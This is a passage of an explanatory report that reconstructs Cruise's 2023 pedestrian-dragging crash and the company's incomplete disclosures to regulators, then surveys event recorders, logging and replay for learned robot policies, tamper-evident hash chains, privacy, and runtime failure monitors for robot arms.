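On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It did this further harm by moving again, whereas the robotaxis stranded in San Francisco and Wuhan were dangerous because they stayed where they had stopped.

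Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) after blacking out many details of its software.

### The crash second by second

The pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane. Exponent used video and the Cruise car's recorded data to reconstruct what followed. Times are measured from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

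| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
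| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Rising to at most 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A wheel fault triggers an immediate stop | Not published |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, far too short for a remote assistant to intervene. The main documents give the same sequence of movements. Quinn Emanuel also gives a distance of about 20 feet, while Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) includes no distances or speeds.

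Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. To avoid her, the Cruise car had to issue a brake command by the moment she landed, but it issued one about half a second later. It could have braked in time only by anticipating that the first collision might throw her into its lane. Its predictions were consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but the software did not account for that possibility when planning its own path.

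The dragging was more clearly avoidable. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response according to the type of object, the side of the car it hit and the likely severity. It chose an emergency stop for severe collisions. For milder ones, it could choose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moved out of traffic.

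The software located the impact using its latest estimate of the woman's position. Just before contact, the lidar sensors used for this estimate detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software was no longer tracking her accurately. It placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the impact as a side collision, and therefore commanded the car to pull over.

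The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the manoeuvre, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software rejected the location and the car drove on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite misjudging the collision.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped dragging her only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly said that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block.

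Exponent rejected the explanation that the car dragged the woman because it failed to recognize her as a person, since the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. Better recognition of people would have helped only if it had also improved the estimate of her position.

The car's anti-lock brakes also gave evidence of a problem, reacting when the wheel ran over the pedestrian, 1.6 seconds before the car started moving again. Engineers could use such signals in a rule that keeps a car still after it hits a person-sized object whose position is uncertain. This would leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor bumps, but on a 25 mph street that is usually the smaller risk.

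The prediction software, which used deep learning, is the only component that the public documents clearly identify as learned. The decision to pull over appears to have come from fixed rules applied to an incorrect position.

### Recovering the cause from the logs

The video showed that the car had moved again but not why, since a deliberate pull-over can look much like a brake fault from outside. To find the reason, Exponent went through the recorded data frame by frame in Webviz, Cruise's visualization tool, and compared the software's estimates with the woman's actual position. It also examined wheel speeds, Cruise's design documents and the car itself.

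This work helped rule out a hardware failure, which was plausible because technicians had recalibrated the car's right front camera that morning after a request from the car's system. Exponent found that the calibration tests had confirmed the repair and saw no sign that a hardware failure had contributed to the crash.

Such a diagnosis is easier when software records its intermediate conclusions. A single network that turns camera images directly into movement commands may log only the images and commands, with no entry for "side collision". Investigators would then have to rerun the policy on altered inputs, which is slower.

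### Another 23 days of driving

On the afternoon after the crash, engineers and safety staff asked Cruise's leaders whether to ground the fleet until a quick fix was ready. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits.

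In the meantime, Cruise searched its driving history and ran simulations to estimate how often the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury. After about three weeks, it put the rate at one every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash itself is evidence for the more frequent end of that range. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles, and the chance of at least one such collision in that distance is 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles and 5% at one per 100 million.

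Rolling back to a recent version would not have helped, because the recall covered software dating back to October 2021. Cruise wrote a forward fix and said the car would have stayed still with it. Disabling pull-overs after contact with anything other than a vehicle would have been a narrower measure than grounding the fleet. It would have required only a way to change that one rule, not better tracking.

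### What staff knew by the next morning

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before its car pulled over. The video showed that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and executives concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise.

Better evidence was slow to reach them. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had come to rest. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting his pictures in the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data. Cruise did not interview its remote assistants until 10 October, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what they had seen.

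At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car might have moved with the woman underneath. He had inferred this possibility from remote assistance centre data, without the video. Staff discussed it at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. But the press office kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

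Cruise briefed five sets of officials that day:

| Officials | Video | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | Full video, with connection trouble | None |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Full video, interrupted | None; Cruise sent the file at 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | None; Cruise sent the file on 13 October |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m., by phone | None | None; Cruise sent the file on 19 October |
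| City transport, police and fire, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, no trouble | Officials noticed the movement and asked |

The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. The highway patrol supported the DMV's account, according to CalMatters (2023). Cruise insisted that it had shown the complete video, although one of its own participants remembered it the way the DMV did. A forensic search of Wood's computer could not determine which account was right. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that the officials may well have been unable to see the end.

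### Poor connection or poor judgement

Cruise employees blamed Wood's internet connection. He apologized for it in a message right after the DMV meeting, so the trouble was real. The afternoon briefing also supports this explanation, because the video played smoothly there and city officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath.

Cruise could have described the dragging in words despite the poor connection, but it did not. Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the dragging the "biggest issue", and staff had prepared an answer in case the agency asked. Afterwards, another lawyer wrote that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Cruise sent the video file that afternoon but did not point out what NHTSA had missed. It also left the dragging out of an email to the DMV's director, the phone call with the CPUC and its first two written crash reports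 to NHTSA, none of which depended on a video link.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that connection problems had hampered the briefings, but attributed Cruise's failure to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and a lack of coordination. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The firm found some evidence that employees were relieved when the DMV missed the dragging. It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, partly because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the same day.

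That finding calls for caution. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and its report does not cover GM's internal discussions, as Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024). The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The prosecutors' announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, concerns the written report, not the video calls. Cruise made the admission in an agreement that let it avoid prosecution, so it is weak evidence of what any particular employee intended. But it is stronger evidence about the written report than the company's own earlier investigation.

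### Suspension, recall and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing on 24 October, effective immediately and with no set end date, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The DMV's reasons included the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems on 2 November. By then, NHTSA was investigating whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, based on this crash and three other incidents.

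Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed the largest penalty, $1.5 million, for the incomplete crash reports. The order also required Cruise to report regularly for two years on its software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. When Cruise reviewed its older crash reports, it found four more that needed additional details.

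### Preserving the evidence

Cruise could easily have lost access to the car and its data. Emergency crews told the remote assistant to power the car down, and police could have impounded it. Cruise gave the police the 14-second video in return for permission to take the car to its own building, where the company began copying the data at about 1:30 a.m. A robot that keeps recent data only in working memory would lose it when someone cuts the power, so robots have to save their records to permanent storage continuously.

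Before anyone restarts, repairs or updates a machine after an incident, staff should copy:

- the logs, from well before the incident until someone has secured the machine;
- the exact policy, settings, calibration and map that it was using;
- data held elsewhere, such as remote assistants' recordings and messages;
- photographs from the scene and statements from everyone who saw or heard the incident.

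The map is easy to overlook, but if Cruise had corrected the lane edge in a routine update without keeping the old map, Exponent might never have found that part of the cause. Staff should also record a hash of each file so they can detect later changes. The rest of the fleet can still receive an urgent fix, as long as the operator keeps the old version and leaves the machine from the incident untouched.

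### One person responsible for the facts

More than 200 employees passed through Cruise's online "war room", but Quinn Emanuel said there was "no captain of the ship". Cruise had an incident playbook, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it required too much manual work. Some people who briefed officials had not seen the full video beforehand.

The paralegal who drafted the first written report did not know about the dragging. For the ten-day update, he asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, particularly the woman's condition. One said no, but was referring only to her condition. The paralegal then told NHTSA that nothing had changed.

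One person should therefore maintain the factual account as a timeline that gives the source of each entry and marks what is still uncertain. Everyone who speaks to officials or reporters should work from the latest version. That person need not handle every briefing. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had left too much to Wood, an engineer, and recommended that a senior engineer or safety chief and a regulatory lawyer both approve each crash report.

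### Giving investigators the complete sequence

Some Cruise employees believed that the crash report had to cover only the collision, although the form asked for details from before, during and after the crash. It is safer to continue the account until the machine is at rest and no longer endangers anyone. If a warehouse robot knocks someone down and then reverses over their hand, an account that ends with the fall leaves out an injury that a different response could have prevented.

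Operators should describe every movement in writing, send the original video file instead of relying on screen sharing, and correct earlier statements that turn out to be wrong. Cruise's leaders decided not to amend their public statement because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Three days later, Forbes reported the dragging, citing a local politician.

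## Flight recorders, vehicle recorders and what a robot should log

Exponent could explain the Cruise crash because the car had recorded both its movements and what its software inferred at each moment. Most recorder rules require much less. These rules follow aviation's model, where investigators have used recorders for more than sixty years.

### Why aircraft recorders work

Flight data recorders first appeared in 1958, on larger aircraft, and modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). US rules require newer large airliners to record at least 88 parameters, such as airspeed, control positions and autopilot modes. The rules also specify how accurately and how often to sample each one, so investigators know what data to expect, whoever built the aircraft. The recorder keeps at least the last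 25 hours of data.

A flight recorder's memory sits in a case that can survive an impact of 3,400 times gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and a month under 6,000 metres of water. A warehouse robot hardly needs that much protection, but a car or drone whose battery could catch fire may need some of it. As of February 2026, the UN working group on vehicle recorders had not settled the question of fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

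Aircraft recordings share a time reference, so investigators can match a word spoken in the cockpit to a movement of the controls. A robot often contains several computers with separate clocks. If the camera's clock runs 0.1 seconds ahead of the motor controller's, an arm moving at 1 metre per second will appear in each image 10 centimetres from the position logged for that time. The arm's braking may also appear in the log before the image of the person it braked for.

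Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. It requires an independent authority to investigate, with the sole objective of preventing accidents, and leaves others to assign blame. Cruise, by contrast, chose and paid the engineers who examined its logs.

Airlines also analyse recordings from flights on which nothing went wrong. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, requires this for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes. Software searches each flight for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast, and staff look for trends. If approaches to one runway are often too steep, the airline can change its procedure before there is an accident. A fleet operator could similarly look for robots that increasingly need two attempts to grasp a box.

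### What vehicle recorders capture

The US rule on crash recorders, Part 563, currently requires 5 seconds of data from before a crash, at two samples a second. NHTSA found that 5 seconds was often too short to cover the critical manoeuvres when cars crashed at intersections or left the road. In December 2024 it raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which gives 200 samples of each quantity instead of 10.

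Carmakers asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) now phases in the change. It applies to 25% of a maker's vehicles from 1 September 2028 and rises in yearly steps to 100% from 1 September 2031, with later dates for small makers. The rule covers only recorders that makers install voluntarily. One safety group said over 99% of vehicles have them.

One of the makers' objections, that longer recordings need more reserve power, is relevant to robots. A recorder holds the latest seconds of data in temporary memory, and it needs enough reserve power to copy them to permanent storage after a crash cuts the main supply.

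A US recorder saves data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 0.15 seconds. Hitting a person seldom changes a car's speed that much. An 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour slows by about 1.1 kilometres per hour (30 × 70/1,870) when it hits a stationary 70-kilogram person. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may therefore leave no recording, as Chen and Hynd (2025) warn in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*.

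The UN's data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) keeps a time-stamped list of events, such as the automated system taking control, asking a person to take over, detecting a collision or starting a minimal risk manoeuvre. A trigger also starts a more detailed recording. Chen and Hynd explain that the list can establish whether the system or a person was driving, which in Great Britain determines who is legally liable.

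A UN forum voted in June 2026 for the first global rules on fully automated driving, which require a recording system. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. However, a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to one part, Regulation 185, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A proposed amendment to the draft, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, required camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. The drafters changed the recording specifications again in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

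China's standard GB 44497 took effect on 1 January 2026. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) divides recorders into two types. Type I saves data around particular events, including collisions and moments when the driving system requests braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. Type II also records continuously while the system is driving. Cars and light vans may have either, but buses and heavier trucks must have Type II. Since September 2026, guidance has let Chinese courts demand complete event records from makers and operators when they need to establish a crash's cause, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

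| Rule | When it saves data | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Airbag deployment or a sharp change of speed | Speed, braking, throttle |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Listed events, with more detail around triggers | Who was driving, takeover requests, faults, stops |
| China GB 44497, Type I | Listed events, collisions and hard braking requests | Data from around each event |
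| China GB 44497, Type II | Whenever the automated system is driving | Continuous data plus events |

An older California law comes closer to what an investigator of a learned policy needs. The 2012 law, on driverless vehicles, requires at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. That data would not cover the dragging in the Cruise crash, which began almost two seconds after the first contact.

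These records may not explain why a neural network made its choice. If a driverless car steers into a cyclist, a DSSAD can show that the automated system was in control and when it turned. It may also hold images of the cyclist. But video compression alters images, and the network usually receives a smaller, processed version of them, so the recording may not contain the exact numbers the network acted on. Investigators need both those numbers and the network's weights to reproduce the decision reliably. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2025) criticizes existing standards more broadly, including Part 563, for lacking the detailed design requirements that automated driving needs.

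### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. They called it "ethical" because they considered it irresponsible to deploy social robots (robots designed to interact with people) without one.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that the device, by recording the robot's internal reasoning, would let investigators discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is plausible for the robots the paper discusses, which have a separate module for ethical reasoning, but a neural network may have no sequence of reasons to record. Winfield later acknowledged, in a paper on the draft transparency standard IEEE P7001, that transparency might be very difficult to design into neural networks.

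The 2022 paper includes a draft open standard for the recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. Each record carries the date and time, and may include sensor readings and each motor's commanded and actual positions. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. An optional field holds a code for the robot's decision and a reason, such as "obstacle detected". For a learned policy, that field would either stay empty or contain an explanation that did not come from the policy itself.

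The suggested sampling rates are also too low for fast robots. By default, the recorder saves movements every 2 seconds and a camera image every 10 seconds. GR00T N1 outputs 240 actions in 2 seconds, and the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped and set off again in less than 2 seconds.

The researchers built versions of the recorder for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). They also staged mock accidents, in which some volunteers acted out a scene and others, who had not seen it, investigated. According to the RoboTIPS project, the investigators in the first mock accident correctly worked out the robot's role.

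A trial in February 2024, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), gave a more mixed result. In the scenario, a warehouse worker called "Paul" wears a powered frame that strengthens his arms. He scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later, the frame loses power and freezes while Paul is lifting a box, and the box hits his face. The recorder saved 12 values once a second. All of them dropped to zero at the time of the second accident, and the investigators correctly concluded that the power had failed.

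Investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from logging the sensors that measure muscle activity. The recorder also took only one sample a second, so it could have missed a push, which can be over in half a second. On another robot, the same zero readings might also have come from a broken link to the recorder. A recorder should therefore have its own power supply and log which of its channels are working.

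### A log for a learned policy

Engineers who work on humanoid robots want much more data than the draft standard requires. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording the sensors, the robot's configuration, the state of its current behaviour and the controllers' variables, ideally without loss of quality. Supervising a live robot takes so much attention that staff often have to find the cause of a failure afterwards.

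For a learned policy, the following fields would let an investigator repeat a decision and see what happened to it afterwards.

| Field | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Identifies the exact network, even if two versions have the same name |
| Hashes of the other software, settings, calibration and map | The same network can act differently after a camera moves or a speed limit changes |
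| Inputs as the network received them | Replay needs the same numbers, including the instruction and joint positions |
| Memory carried over from earlier steps | Some policies respond to past images as well as the current one |
| The complete action chunk | Shows what the policy requested before other software changed it |
| Motor commands and measured movement | Separates a bad command from a motor that failed to carry it out |
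| Random seed | Many policies build their actions from random numbers, and the seed reproduces them |
| Times of image capture, computation and movement, on one clock | Reveals late or missing images |
| Runtime monitor's scores and alarm threshold | Shows whether the monitor missed the failure or staff missed the alarm |
| Switches to and from the fallback controller, with the trigger | Separates harm from the policy and harm from the fallback |
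| Human commands, and what the person could see | Preserves errors such as the remote agent's wrong answer about a school bus |

A hash identifies a file but cannot recreate it, so the operator also has to keep every set of weights it has deployed. A network with 3 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 6 gigabytes. Hashing it takes seconds, so the robot can compute the hash once, when it loads the network, and write it in each log file.

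Some policies also generate a short plan in words before they act. The log should include this plan, but investigators should treat it as another output of the network, because it may not describe what caused the movement.

### Replaying a decision

Before engineers use replay to test a suspected cause or compare old and new versions, they should run the original version with the original inputs and seed. If the action does not match the log, the record is incomplete or the fault is in the robot's hardware or timing.

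If the log lacks the random seed, engineers have to repeat the replay with many different seeds. Suppose a policy chooses the dangerous action in 5% of runs. Ten replays would all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Engineers would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Even with the seed, the result of a replay may differ slightly between runs. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when worked from left to right, because the computer rounds away the 1, but gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs or chip models. The effect on an action is usually tiny, but it can decide a close choice between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.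 Investigators should therefore use the same type of computer as the robot's and, if the replay varies, report how often each action occurs.

Replay becomes less realistic once a new version acts differently from the old one. Suppose the old version of a car's software braked at 1 metre per second squared and the new one brakes at 4. The new car would be 1.5 metres behind the recorded position after one second and 6 metres behind after two, so the recorded images would show the road from the wrong place. People would also have reacted differently. For example, a pedestrian who jumped back from the old car might have kept walking in front of the new one.

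A simulator can generate new images and let the pedestrian react, but the result depends on the simulator's assumptions about pedestrians. Replay gives good evidence about the first action that differs from the recorded one, but much weaker evidence about whether that action would have prevented the accident.

Another approach is to fit a simpler, readable model to the policy's behaviour. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) uses such a model to diagnose faulty sensors by tracing how each sensor contributes to a robot's actions. The paper does not claim that the simple model reveals how the original network works. It tests one policy in simulation and leaves vision-language-action models to future work.

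### How much data this produces

Video takes up most of the space. Six cameras that each produce 8 megabits a second generate 48 megabits a second, or 21.6 gigabytes an hour. A robot that works ten hours a day produces 216 gigabytes daily, and 1,000 such robots produce 216 terabytes. Keeping it all for 30 days would take about 6.5 petabytes. Uploading each day's video during the 14 hours when the robots are idle would need an average of 34 megabits a second from every robot.

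Other data takes up much less space than video. Fifty numbers of 4 bytes each, saved 120 times a second, take up 86 megabytes an hour, 0.4% as much as the video. An operator can therefore keep joint positions, commands, monitor scores and timings for months, even if it has to delete most of the video within days.

Exact inputs don't have to take up much more space than ordinary video. Many VLAs shrink each image to about 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. At 3 bytes per pixel and ten images a second, six cameras produce 9 megabytes a second, which lossless compression can reduce. Replay needs those small images, but a human investigator may also want the sharper video to read a label or recognize an object.

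### Ring buffers and their triggers

The usual way to limit storage is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. A 1-terabyte ring buffer holds 46 hours of the video above, or more than four working days. When a trigger occurs, the recorder locks the surrounding data so new data can't overwrite it. A clip that runs from one minute before the trigger to one minute after takes up 720 megabytes. If each robot saves 20 of these clips a day, the fleet keeps 14.4 terabytes daily instead of 216.

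Sensible triggers for a robot include collisions, emergency stops, monitor alarms, switches to the fallback controller and human interventions. Choosing the thresholds is difficult. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by the industry associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for recordings to be stored over several months. The associations represent companies that would have to build the recorders, but the technical problem is real, because recordings of ordinary braking leave less memory for accidents.

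A trigger can also depend on the software that failed. China's hard-braking trigger responds to a request from the driving system, so it won't activate if the system fails to detect a cyclist, although a hard enough collision would still trigger the recorder. Waymo's cars passed school buses at low speed without hitting anything, and a recorder triggered only by hard braking or a crash might have saved none of those events.

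Slow faults are harder still. Suppose a robot's camera mount loosens and the camera turns by 0.1 degrees a day. At a reach of 0.7 metres, an object's apparent position shifts by 1.2 millimetres a day. After ten working days the error is 12 millimetres, and the robot starts to drop small items. The trigger saves a clip of the first drop, but by then the ring buffer has overwritten more than half of the data from the drift.

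The small numerical log would still contain the gradual change, but somebody would have to look for it. Operators can also save video at random times. Saving 1% of working time produces six minutes of video per robot per day, or 2.2 terabytes across the fleet. These samples also show how often the robots meet a particular situation, which the operator needs to know to calculate a failure rate.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Review on Advanced Autonomous Driving Data Acquisition and Storage Technology* that current methods collect much noisy and redundant data. They describe an alternative based on Tesla's "shadow mode", in which driving software runs in the background while a person drives. The vehicle can then record mainly when the software and the driver disagree. A robot could compare two policy versions in the same way, but the comparison would miss errors that both versions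 make.

In a fleet, a trigger on one machine can also preserve data on others. If one robot falls on a wet ramp, the operator can order every robot that used the ramp that day to lock its recording. The order has to arrive before the robots' ring buffers overwrite the data.

### Making changes to the log detectable

An operator, an employee or an intruder may want to alter a log after an accident. The ethical black box draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum for each record. This can catch accidental damage, but someone who changes a record on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match.

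A hash chain makes this harder. The recorder calculates a cryptographic hash of each record together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, hₙ is its hash, and H is a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If someone changes record 500 in a log of 1,000, every recomputed hash from 500 onwards will differ from the stored one.

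Someone who controls the recorder can recalculate all 501 hashes in the chain, so the robot has to send its latest hash regularly to an organization that the operator does not control, such as an insurer or regulator. Sending a hash of 32 bytes, a common size, every minute for ten hours a day adds up to 19 kilobytes per robot per day and reveals nothing about the video. An intruder can then secretly change only the records made since the last hash was sent, which is normally a minute's worth at most, but more if the robot has been offline.

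A hash chain can show that someone altered or removed a record, but it cannot recover the original or show that it was true. An intruder who controls the robot can write false data into a valid chain. A separate recorder that receives data directly from the sensors offers better protection.

Outside investigators also need access to the data, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that they often depend on the provider's voluntary cooperation. The paper recommends that developers build in durable logs and versions whose identity others can verify, and argues that people will use these only if they become cheap and automatic.

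In comments on the US rule, an IEEE group also warned NHTSA that unauthorized people could use a car's diagnostic port to obtain or delete crash data. It wanted the agency to require encrypted digital keys under the IEEE 1616.1 standard. NHTSA's 2026 rule instead deals with the timetable for longer recordings.

### Recording people's homes and streets

A thousand household robots working ten hours a day would film 10,000 hours of home life daily, from six angles. The recordings may show children, medicines, visitors and the times when nobody is at home. The owner may have agreed to the recording, but guests and passers-by usually have not.

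Such pictures have already leaked. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had photographed people at home, including a woman on a toilet. Workers hired to label the images for training had shared some in online groups. iRobot said the people with the test robots had agreed to the data collection, but they probably did not expect the pictures to appear online.

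The requirements of UN Regulation 160, the rule for ordinary crash recorders, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event, according to the text on EUR-Lex. This protects drivers' privacy, but it would be unworkable for a robot fleet, because an investigator who does not know which robot made a recording, or when, cannot match it to a software version or to another robot's log. Fleet operators have to protect this information in other ways.

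Blurring faces is a common way to protect privacy, but it changes the image, so replaying it through the policy may no longer produce the original action. An operator could instead keep the exact images encrypted for a few days and a blurred copy for longer. It could also require two people, one from outside the engineering team, to approve each decryption. Permission to use a recording for an accident investigation should not automatically cover training the next policy.

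An operator can delete a video file without breaking the hash chain if the chain contains only the file's hash and the operator keeps that hash. Anyone can then verify the remaining records and see that the file once existed.

How long to keep video depends partly on how quickly people report problems. The Austin school district reviewed its own bus footage weeks after some of the passes, by which time a 46-hour ring buffer would have overwritten the cars' recordings. Keeping every robot's video for months would solve this but would greatly reduce people's privacy. A home robot could instead store its video on board and give the household a button that protects the last few hours from being overwritten. Residents could then save footage of a fault that no trigger had caught, and they would know what footage the company was going to see.

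## Detecting failures of robot policies while they run

An alarm from a runtime monitor can trigger the saving of a recording before new data overwrites it. The alarm is more valuable when it stops a robot before the robot drops a dish or jams its gripper. The monitor has to do this without an explanation of the policy's decisions.

A failure detector only needs a measurable signal that differs between successful and failed runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. Jiang and colleagues' warning about decoding a network's internal activity matters less for detection than for an investigation, because a signal can predict failure without causing it.

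Most of this research uses robot arms. The policies are learned networks that control the movements directly, so the learned component's role is much clearer than in the car incidents.

### Four signals of failure

One sign of failure is disagreement between successive plans. Sentinel, a monitor that Christopher Agia and colleagues at Stanford published in 2024, looks for this disagreement where successive action chunks overlap. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, the robot carries out 8, and the policy then plans again. The last 8 actions of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. If the plans keep changing, the robot is probably moving erratically. Many policies choose at random among several good movements, so comparing two plans could be misleading. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures how far their distribution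 has shifted.

This check misses a robot that is stuck and keeps producing the same plan. Sentinel therefore also gives video of the robot to a vision-language model, which answers questions about whether the task is progressing. This second check is slower, but a stalled robot seldom needs stopping within a fraction of a second. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that the two checks together detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tests. Those tests used policies that each performed a single task, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on today's general-purpose VLAs.

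Unfamiliar inputs or outputs are another signal of failure. FAIL-Detect (2025) trains a second network on successful runs only. The network learns to map typical data close to zero, and the score is the squared distance from zero, so unfamiliar inputs score higher. FIPER (2025) combines the novelty of the camera images with uncertainty about the action, which it measures by sampling many plans and checking how widely they scatter. However, an unfamiliar input such as a new tablecloth may raise a monitor's score without affecting the robot's performance.

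SAFE (2025) trains a small classifier on the policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes to choose an action. The training data includes both successful and failed runs, and the classifier estimates the chance of failure at each moment. The check takes well under a millisecond because the policy already computes the activations. But training requires collecting failed runs first, and the classifier is specific to one network.

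A monitor can also estimate progress through the task. Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters that trained on many robots' videos, does this from images. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found that a much simpler model can estimate progress from the policy's own activations. Their probe is a weighted sum of those activations, fitted to successful runs to predict the share of the task that remains. Its score is

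s = (estimated share remaining) − (1 − t/μ)

where t is the time since the start and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 40 seconds, half the task should remain after 20 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3, meaning that the robot is well behind schedule. The probe needs no failed runs for training, but a slow run that would eventually succeed can also trigger an alarm.

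### Setting the alarm threshold

All these monitors produce a score for each moment, and engineers have to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. A fixed threshold can work poorly because normal scores may rise during difficult steps such as grasping. Several recent monitors instead use functional conformal prediction, which gives each moment its own threshold. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, describe the procedure for their own monitor:

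1. The monitor gives each moment t a score sₜ, with higher scores for likelier failure.
2. Engineers collect scores from successful runs that the monitor did not train on and divide these calibration runs into two groups.
3. From the first group, they calculate the average score μₜ at each moment. They also calculate a spread σₜ, which is the largest deviation from that average after leaving out the most extreme runs.
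4. For each run in the second group, they find the worst moment, D = max (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ.
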